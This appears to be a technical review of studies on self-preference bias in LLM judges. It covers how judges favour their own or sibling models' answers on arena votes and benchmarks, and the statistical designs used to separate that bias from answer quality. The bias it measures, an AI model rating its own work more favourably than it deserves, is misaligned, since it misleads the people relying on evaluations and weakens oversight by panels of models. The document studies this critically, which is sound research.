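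*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* sorted answers by how predictable they were to each judge. If predictability fully explained self-preference, there should be none among highly predictable answers. On a coding benchmark, the most predictable quarter of answers still had a self-preference ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference. On medical questions the ratio was only 1.03. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges' preferences between languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and the judge's choice.

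Even as a partial cause, a taste for predictable text could affect verdicts on any arena prompt, unlike a repeated algebra mistake.

### Newer judges on arena votes

Few studies have tested newer judges against arena votes, and the most relevant ones use measures other than equal opportunity. The closest to a repeat is the site's own study, *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), which reports that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. According to the summary in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, including battles in which the judge had written one of the answers. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models.

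The 70% is a ratio, which makes it hard to compare with the 2023 data. If voters chose a model's answer half the time, the model would have to choose it 85% of the time to reach 70%. In 2023, GPT-4 chose its own answer only about 3% more often than voters did, but voters chose it in 88% of decided pairs, so even a judge that always picked itself would have done so only 14% more often than voters. Noise in the votes is also a weaker explanation for the newer figure, provided the models were fairly evenly matched, as the leading models on the site now are.

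A difference in taste could still explain part of the apparent self-preference. A model that favors careful caveats will write them and also reward them, whoever the author is. The twelve judges shared tastes that voters lacked. They agreed with one another far more often than with the voter, and when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. At most two of the twelve could have written the answers in any battle, so self-preference can't explain this gap between judges and voters.

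Han and Kim had five judges from three companies assess 4,000 battles from LMArena's release of April to July 2025 votes. Nine older models had written the answers, so no judge assessed its own, and the study measures preference for a company's models rather than self-preference. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the win rate each judge gave a company's models and the win rate voters gave them, with ties counted as half a win. The companies are ordered from left to right roughly by how voters ranked their models.

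| Judge (company) | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

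Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google may be the same illusion as in the worked example, and Haiku's apparent harshness towards Anthropic may be that illusion in reverse. The two rows are nearly the same, and both fall steadily from the models that voters liked most to those they liked least. A judge that shared the voters' preferences but applied them more consistently would show this pattern, because random errors in the votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%. Han and Kim's other results are consistent with this explanation. For 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear gap in the votes, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to recover the voters' preference. For eight of the 23, recovering it from the votes took samples of 50 or more.

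Opus and Sonnet, by contrast, both rated Anthropic's models higher than voters did, and both moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. Voters put Anthropic's three models in the last three places, so noisy votes should have made a steadier judge rate them lower than voters did. This result is therefore better evidence of a real preference, though not necessarily a preference for related models. GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, favoured Anthropic's models even more, but it is a poor comparison. It agreed with voters barely more than chance would predict, possibly because the researchers ran it with reasoning switched off, and a judge choosing almost at random would also rate whichever models voters ranked last higher than voters did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this.

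*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, also finds that most judges favour answers from their own model or family more than human annotators do. The human labels do not come from arena voters, so this result extends the finding to another kind of human reference but does not confirm it for crowd votes.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) asked Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B how confident it was in each verdict and checked that confidence against 53,800 arena votes and against RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs with manually verified labels. The study grouped the pairs by whether either answer came from a Meta model, and the error in the worst group was 16.1% on the arena votes and 6.8% on RewardBench.

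The measured family bias is more than twice as large on the arena, but the measure has no sign, so it does not show whether the judge overrated or underrated Meta's models. The error on the arena votes probably comes from general overconfidence, because it was also 16.1% when the researchers grouped the pairs by answer order and 16.2% when they grouped them by length. Muse-Glimmer matched the arena voters on only 63% of pairs, against 86% of the labels on RewardBench, and it was overconfident about the votes whoever had written the answers.

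## How can bias be told from quality when there is no answer key?

One vote per battle was not enough to show whether GPT-4 favoured itself, because the same counts fitted both an unbiased judge and a heavily biased one. This problem is not limited to votes. How often a judge picks its own answer depends on how good the answer is, how well the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, and how strongly it favours itself. A single win rate can't determine all three.

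### Three unknowns and one win rate

Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write a judge's choice in the form of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here δ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the other one, and b is the judge's bias towards its own. The formula assumes that the judge perceives the quality gap in full. A factor k for skill relaxes that assumption:

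P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(kδ + b)

A judge with k = 1 responds to the whole gap, and a judge with k = 0 can't see it at all. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 70% of pairs. At least four explanations fit:

| Quality gap δ | Skill k | Bias b | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | better answers, fair judge |
| 1.70 | 0.5 | 0 | much better answers, fair but less perceptive judge |
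| 0 | any | 0.85 | equal answers, biased judge |
| −0.85 | 1 | 1.70 | worse answers, very biased judge |

An answer key gives the sign of δ for every pair in which only one answer is right, which rules out most of these combinations. Without a key, using several judges helps estimate k. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a reliability value for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates it from the verdicts alone, including verdicts on Chatbot Arena conversations. But if all the judges favor the same irrelevant feature, the model will treat that feature as quality. Separating δ from b requires outside information about how good the answers are.

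### Other models as the reference

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues get that information from a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel and the judge compare the same pairs of answers, and the bias score is a subtraction:

bias score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the panel gives them

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models served as judges, comparing their own answers with another model's on 500 examples from each of three sets: AlpacaEval, German-to-English translation, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders.

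In one AlpacaEval comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of pairs. The panel preferred Qwen's answers more often, in 54.5% of pairs, so Qwen's bias score is −2.2 points. Llama split the same pairs evenly, but the panel preferred Llama's answers in only 45.5%, so Llama's score is +4.5 points.

The study concludes that larger models are less biased, but its bias score does not account for a judge's skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, and the 14B version scored 2.1. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate. If the panel gives those answers 8%, as it well might when a tiny model competes with one 140 times its size, the random judge scores 42 points with no bias. The small models may simply be unable to judge. The larger models' scores are harder to explain this way, but they are also much smaller. Among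 three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary chat version scored 2.6 points and two reasoning models scored 4.8 and 0.6, so training a model to reason did not reliably lower the score.

As a check on the panel, people compared answers from the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 on 100 prompts. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and people gave it 63%. The panel and the people chose the same answer on 74 prompts, while two unrelated raters with those win rates would agree on about 54. The agreement is decent, but with so few prompts the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction, so the check can't validate a bias score of 2 or 3 points.

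Awuni and colleagues use a related design in which each judge serves as a reference for the others. Without this correction, the comparison made Qwen, the strongest of their four model families, look biased and Yi, the weakest, look neutral.

The corrected comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. With ties counted as half, Qwen's answers had a support rate of 0.620 from Qwen's judges and 0.544 from other families' judges. For Yi's answers, the rates were 0.497 and 0.421. Both families therefore showed the same self-preference, a gap of 0.076 between the two rates. The gap was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama. On a subset of pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding the human verdict to the statistical model barely changed the family effect.

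### What the panel may share with the judge

A panel of models has biases of its own. For small biases, the formula of Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues implies that

bias score ≈ c × (judge's bias − panel's average bias)

where both biases are towards the judge's answers and c depends on how close the answers are in quality. The researchers assume that the panel's average bias is near zero because the members' individual biases are small or cancel out. If the panel likes the judge's style as much as the judge does, the score is zero however strong the bias. If the panel prefers the opponent's style, a fair judge will appear to favour itself.

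There is direct evidence that models favour others like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers did. They measured the similarity of two models by how far their answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

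similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A simplified version of the measure counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time would then be right together or wrong together on 68% of questions. If they actually match on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities.

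Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge, with the marked model's accuracy held constant. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Choosing a panel of judges from other companies doesn't necessarily solve this, because the effect extended beyond model families. The study also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so stronger panels may be less independent.

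Adding members helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The usual formula for the information in a group of correlated judges is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 9 and r = 0.391, the nine models carry as much information as 2.18 independent ones. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine departed from the human majority, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. At the same correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.7 judges. The result for pairs of answers in RewardBench was similar, at 2.0 out of nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder loss on RewardBench, with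 ten judges worth 3.51, and reports that differences in family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the shared errors.

Models can come to share preferences by training on one another's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean the advantage a model gains when its judge, or a model related to its judge, wrote its training data. They trained copies of two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B had written to 30,000 prompts. The same three models then judged the trained copies on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval.

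The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the midpoint is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two teachers and their students. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, which could mean either that neither judge favoured its own student or that both judges had the same preferences.

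The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher model. With Mistral students, it fell from 23.6% when the judge was the teacher itself to 8.9% when the judge was a close sibling of the teacher and 2.8% when the judge came from a different series in the same family. The judges could not identify their students' answers better than chance, so they didn't need to recognise the source to prefer it. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

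Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions and more on writing and programming. A panel is therefore likely to be less trustworthy on prompts without an answer key, where it is most needed. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues kept models from the judges' families out of their panel for this reason. But most developers don't disclose which models' output they train on, so outsiders can't check that the panel is unrelated to the judge.

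### Third-party ratings in a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings as the reference and estimate skill and bias together. In simplified form, their regression is

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a sibling model) + error

The term a accounts for how lenient or strict a judge is in general, and β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. γ measures self-bias, the remaining difference in how the judge rates its own answers, and λ measures the same difference for answers from other models in its family.

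Their three simulated cases show why the human score must be included. In all three, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, with no other terms, so the judge gives an answer that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.65 if the answer is its own and 0.40 if it isn't. The cases differ only in whether the judge's own answers are worse than, equal to, or better than the other models' answers, which people rate 0.5 on average in every case. The averages in the first column below are illustrative.

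| Human average for the judge's own answers | Judge's average for its own | Judge's average for others | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the weak answers hide almost all of the bias. In the last row, the visible gap is about twice the bias. The regression would recover 0.25 in all three rows.

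Without the term for strictness, a comparison of scores can hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a GPT model called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than other judges scored them. It also ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing ones. Terra apparently scored all answers strictly but its own less strictly, and a direct comparison with other judges' scores would have suggested a bias against its own answers.

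For the real data, nine models answered 596 prompts, including 139 from Chatbot Arena, and then rated all the answers on six criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. Three trained annotators also rated every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models, and the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the size of the self-bias. Most models showed more self-bias on open-ended questions than on summaries. This fits the idea that the setting matters, but the summary tasks also came from older datasets that the models may have trained on.

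The method relies on accurate human ratings. If half the variation in ratings within each group of answers is noise, the regression will estimate a slope of 0.4 when the true slope is 0.8. If the judge's own answers are 0.3 better than the rest, they deserve an extra 0.24 points, but the regression will explain only 0.12 of those and attribute the other 0.12 to self-bias. This is another form of the noisy-vote problem. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though this statistic tends to be low when most ratings are high, as they were here. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings could inflate the estimates. The estimates fell slightly when they removed the weakest models, as this explanation would predict. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the estimated bias, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a positive bias and was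 not one of the stronger models.

The regression also assumes that people and judges value the same qualities in answers, apart from the judges' self-bias. If a judge favors long answers more than people do but writes short ones, that preference can hide its self-bias. Adding length to the regression barely changed the results, but length is only one possible difference. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) started from 47 features of answers to find those that people and LLM judges value differently. People rewarded creative and engaging answers more than the judges did, most clearly on Chatbot Arena. The differences on technical questions were not significant, though the samples were small. So the assumption looks safer for technical prompts than for the rest of an arena.

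### Pairs built to be equal

If two answers are equally good, δ is zero and even a modest preference becomes visible. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Jinming Yang and colleagues try to construct such pairs. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Each judge then compared its own answers with their equals in both orders, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same:

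bias = (rate of picking its own answer in both orders) − (baseline rate)

To measure the baseline, the researchers designate one of two equally good answers by other models as the target and count how often the judge picks it in both orders.

On this measure, eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three had scores close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307, because it picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229.

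The study's finding that more capable judges are not reliably less biased is well supported. Yang and colleagues measured each judge's skill by how often it picked the better answer in 100 pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart. The published values give a correlation of about 0.17 between skill and bias, and about 0.34 between skill and the size of the bias in either direction. With only 20 models, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero. Part of the second correlation also comes from how bias is scored, because a judge whose verdicts depend mostly on order rarely picks the same answer in both orders, so its bias score has to be small. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline, and its bias score was −0.001.

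The baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length and style, though it was meant to leave only self-preference. Either answer in a baseline pair could have been the target, so the baseline is roughly half the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whichever style the judge prefers. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would pick its own answer every time. Its baseline would be 50% and its bias 0.5, even though it would treat anyone else's long answer the same way. LongCat's 0.307 may therefore be a preference for a style that LongCat happens to write in.

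Someone also has to decide which answers are equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 allowed between "equal" answers. Averaging the two scores removes only some of this noise, and the rest matters most when the models differ in strength. If a strong model's answers usually deserve a 9 and a weak model's a 7, and two of their answers both receive an 8, the strong model's answer was probably underrated and the weak model's overrated. A good judge would often prefer the strong model's answer, and if that model is the judge, its correct choice is counted as bias. This can't explain why Claude, which wrote some of the best answers, tended to reject them as a judge.

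Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. This is reasonable support for the labels because the researchers had deliberately picked close cases, but about one pair in five is still in dispute.

The study's results by task type are not usable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's bias on text generation is 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another, and neither is easy to reconcile with an overall score of 0.124.

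The 31.5% reduction in bias comes from a different judging prompt, which has the model compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before deciding. The researchers tried it on four models with high positive scores. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three models' bias must have fallen by only about 10% to 20% on average, depending on how the study computed its overall figure. The researchers describe the final verdict as a majority vote over the five criteria, but the published prompt allows only a single letter as output, so there are no separate verdicts to count. It is unknown whether the prompt would help most judges, including those that undervalue their own answers.

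### Which design could run on arena data?

For each battle, Arena's public releases contain the prompt, two answers, the names of the models and one vote. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) had LLM judges reassess 4,676 battles from a release of about 100,000, and they agreed with the individual votes just under 70% of the time.

The equal-quality design doesn't fit arena battles because its baseline needs at least two other models' answers to the same prompt, and a battle has only one. The control group in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also requires an extra answer. Researchers could generate more answers, but nobody would have voted on them. A tie vote might identify an equal pair, though one user's tie is weak evidence that most users would see no difference. A panel could easily judge the existing pairs, but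 its tastes would then replace the voters' as the reference.

A regression is the best fit, with one change. Instead of relying on a single vote to measure the quality of an answer, it can use each model's Bradley-Terry strength, which draws on thousands of votes:

log-odds that the judge picks A = k × (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × s

Here s is 1 if A is the judge's own answer, −1 if B is, and 0 if neither is. Battles between other models determine k, and battles that include the judge's own answers then determine γ. A judge that shares the voters' preferences but applies them more consistently will have k above 1, and its γ should stay near zero. This removes most of the apparent bias that noisy votes created in the equal-opportunity score.

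It still can't separate self-preference from a preference for features that are common in the judge's own answers, such as careful caveats. Adding length and formatting to the regression would help. So would running several judges on the same battles, as in the corrected comparison by Awuni and colleagues. If other judges also rate the judge's answers higher than voters do, the cause is probably a shared preference for such features rather than self-preference.

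Correcting a judge's win rates doesn't always require knowing why it disagrees with voters. How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025) treats arena votes as the truth and uses 10% of the battles to correct the win rates that GPT-4.1-mini gives on the other 90%. This can bring a model's win rate closer to the voters'.

Measuring γ is harder because the judge has to be one of the models in the release, and some of those models may have been retired by the time the data are public. The number of battles also limits precision. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses 23,284 human votes on 20 models after removing ties, or about 2,300 battles per model on average. If a judge disagrees with voters on 30% of its own battles, the difference between the win rate it gives itself and the one voters give it has a margin of error of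 about 2.2 percentage points. That is roughly as large as the bias that Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-14B.

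## How much self-preference is left once judges are compared with a control group?

A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it favours its own work, or because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by checking how often the judge picks another model's wrong answer to the same question. They use this control both on tasks with an answer key and on open-ended tasks, so we can compare the two kinds of task directly.

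### Swapping one wrong answer for another

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. An opponent model answered 12, and the judge answered 15 when it solved the same problem. When the judge compares the two answers, it gives its own a 60% chance of being better. As a control, the researchers replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer, say 18, and repeat the comparison. If the judge gives the 18 a 53% chance, it mostly couldn't tell right from wrong, and only 7 of the 60 percentage points come from anything particular to its own answer. If it gives the 18 only a 10% chance, the difference is 50 points, and self-preference becomes a serious possible explanation.

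For each question, the calculation is

difference = P(judge picks its own answer over the opponent's) − P(judge picks the other model's answer over the opponent's)

The last term is the control-group baseline. Both the judge's answer and its replacement must lose to the opponent's answer according to the reference. If several models have a losing answer, the researchers average over them. They also show the judge each pair in both orders and average its probabilities. The self-preference that remains is the mean difference over all cases where the judge's own answer is worse.

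A t-test then checks whether this mean is above zero:

t = mean difference / √(variance of the differences / N)

N is the number of cases. The test is one-sided, so a p-value close to 1 means the judge favored the other models' losing answers over its own.

On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, which leaves 20.0 points of self-preference. There were only 20 such cases, but the p-value is 0.0004, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly 10 to 30 points. The 54.1% figure is far below the 86% in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, probably because that average gave every opponent equal weight.

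### What disappears and what remains

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 judges and nine datasets. They conclude that 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappears. The remainder is still significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset.

The 89.6% matches the average percentage fall across all combinations except those on news summaries. Percentage falls are hard to interpret here because the starting figure includes guessing. A judge that flips a coin picks its own worse answer half the time and, when that answer is replaced, picks the replacement half the time too, so it shows a fall of 100% despite having no bias. The fall can also exceed 100%. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B's figure was 18.7% for its own wrong answers and 31.3% for other models' wrong answers, which counts as a fall of 167% and raises the MMLU average.

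The remainders, in percentage points, are a better basis for comparing tasks. The table gives plain averages over the judges tested on each one.

| Task | Reference | Judges | Before control | Remainder | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | answer key | 11 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 98.8% |
| MBPP+ | unit tests | 11 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 86.6% |
| MMLU | answer key | 11 | 49.1 | 6.9 | 93.5% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | answer key | 3 | 32.9 | −2.5 | 108.7% |
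| AlpacaEval | panel of models | 8 | 38.4 | 6.6 | 79.2% |
| Translation | panel of models | 3 | 32.2 | 4.8 | 82.6% |
| TruthfulQA | panel of models | 3 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 67.6% |
| News summaries | GPT-5 | 2 | 48.3 | −20.7 | 142.9% |

After judges are compared with a control group, almost the same amount of self-preference is left on MMLU (6.9 points) as on AlpacaEval (6.6 points). This is only a small percentage of the original self-preference on MMLU, but a much larger percentage on AlpacaEval.

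A remaining self-preference of 7 points raises a judge's overall win rate by less than 7 points, because it applies only to pairs the judge should lose. If the judge should lose 40% of its pairs, its overall win rate rises by 2.8 points.

Roytburg and colleagues think most of the original effect comes from uncertainty, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem is close to guessing when it compares answers, whoever wrote them. As evidence, they measured the entropy of the judge's verdicts, which is 1 when the judge gives each answer 50% and 0 when it is certain. Entropy in comparisons with the judge's own answer had a correlation of 0.85 with entropy in comparisons with the replacement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gives its own answer 80% in one comparison and the replacement 20% in the other has the same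 entropy in both, despite a very strong self-preference.

### The same judges on both kinds of task

The averages in the table cover different sets of judges. Six judges took part in all four of the larger comparisons: four Qwen2.5 models (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These are their average remainders.

| Judges | MATH500 | MBPP+ | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
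| Without Gemma-2-9B | 2.6 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

AlpacaEval has the most remaining self-preference only if Gemma-2-9B is included among the six judges, so this result is only weak support for the idea that self-preference is worse where there is no answer key. Gemma-2-9B has a remainder of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval and none above zero on the other three datasets. Without it, MMLU has the largest remainder. Compared with AlpacaEval, all four Qwen judges favoured themselves more on MMLU, and three of them also did so on MATH500.

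These data don't show a clear divide between verifiable and subjective tasks. About as much self-preference remains on MMLU, which has an answer key, as on AlpacaEval. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that developers' training gives each model its own way of sounding persuasive, which affects its explanations even on multiple-choice questions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Self-preference also varies widely across tasks without an answer key, from 11.0 points on TruthfulQA to −20.7 on news summaries.

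The judge's size has a more regular effect than the type of task. Six Qwen2.5 judges compared their AlpacaEval answers with those of the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Before control | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judges look the most biased without a control group, but show no self-preference when compared with one. The 0.5B model picks its own answer half the time when that answer is worse, but it picks another model's worse answer just as often. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues concluded from the same set of answers that larger models are less biased, but with the control, the larger models are the ones that favour themselves.

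Results on the three verifiable benchmarks agree with this. On all three, the largest judge in each of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families has a higher remainder than the smallest, although the difference is only 1.3 points for Llama on MATH500. The uncontrolled rates in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* rose clearly from the smallest judge to the largest in only five of these nine comparisons. On QuALITY, Llama-4-Scout has a remainder of 6.5 points, and two smaller judges have negative remainders. This fits the original experiment in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, where only the three larger judges showed harmful self-preference.

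### How well do the swapped answers match?

The control assumes that the replacement answer is about as bad as the judge's own, but the researchers know only that both lose to the opponent's. On MATH500, an answer with a slip in the last line is marked wrong, just as complete nonsense is. On open-ended tasks, one answer may lose narrowly and the other badly. A fair judge would give the narrow loser more support, and if the judge had written that answer, its fair verdict would look like self-preference.

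The news summaries probably show the opposite error. The judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the replacement summaries came from newer models. GPT-4's replacements, for example, came from DeepSeek-V3 and two 405-billion-parameter models. A losing summary from one of these may still be better than one from GPT-4. The remainder of about −20 points is therefore weak evidence that the GPT models underrate their own summaries. It also suggests that a poor match could produce much of the 6.6 points on AlpacaEval.

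Roytburg and colleagues found that, across judges and datasets, the judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its replacements, so the models were similar in overall strength, even if particular answers were not. They also found that leaving out replacements from the judge's own family made little difference.

A further test on the three verifiable benchmarks used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge. Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. Repeated mistakes can't explain these gaps, so the cause may be the style of the explanation or the steps it takes. For most of the other judges, the gap was near or below zero.

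This check also shows how imprecise the remainders are. With the standard way of choosing replacements, they average almost exactly zero over the 11 judges, compared with 4.4 points in the main results for the same judges and benchmarks. The gap has no obvious explanation and is as large as most of the differences between tasks.

MATH500 also has few cases, between 20 and 144 per judge, so a single remainder can easily be off by several points. AlpacaEval has 324 to 2,261 cases per judge, but some prompts must be counted more than once, because Qwen2.5-0.5B has 1,476 cases against one opponent and AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts. Repeated cases add less information than new ones, so the p-values are probably too small.

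AlpacaEval is also not an arena. A panel of three models decided which answers were worse, and pairs of these models agreed at 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the "worse" answers are therefore probably better, and a judge that prefers them is right. Roytburg and colleagues recommend using human labels instead. Even with perfect labels, the control would count a judge's preference for features common in its own answers as self-preference.

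### Does reasoning first still help?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues tested five judges this way and found mixed results once they added the control. These are the average remainders for the same five judges:

| Benchmark | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
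|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 4.8 | 2.1 |

Reasoning seems to reduce self-preference on MMLU and code but increase it on mathematics, where a judge should gain the most from working through the problem again. Most of the increase on MATH500 comes from Qwen2.5-14B, which rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points, and Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 9.4 to 18.9. The two conditions also cover different cases. On MMLU, each judge has 58 to 145 cases without reasoning and 591 to 887 with it, so part of the change may come from the questions.

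More reasoning doesn't clearly reduce self-preference in newer judges either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges checked whether answers met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. The study divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.98 at the default setting and 1.63 with high effort, although its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The intervals around these ratios are wide. The ratio can also rise when a judge makes fewer errors on both its own and other models' answers, if its errors on other models' answers fall by a larger proportion.

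### Newer judges with other controls

No study has repeated the swap with the current leading models, but several have used related controls. Pombal and colleagues compared 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on both kinds of task. The median ratio was 1.44 on LiveCodeBench, where unit tests determine correctness, 1.07 on instructions that a program can check, and 1.02 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded partly on subjective requirements such as tone. This is the opposite of the expected pattern. Llama 4 Maverick's bias changed direction, with a ratio of 1.34 on code and 0.71 on the medical conversations.

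The HealthBench figures may be too low, because the reference was the majority verdict of five models, and every judge's family had a member among them. The code figures include a ratio of 20 for GPT-5, which judged about 97% of the tests correctly. A ratio can be very large when a judge almost never passes other models' failures. For example, a judge that passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' would have a ratio of 20, but a difference of only 1.9 points. GPT-5's ratio fell when the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty, but it was still 7 to 15 in the three harder groups.

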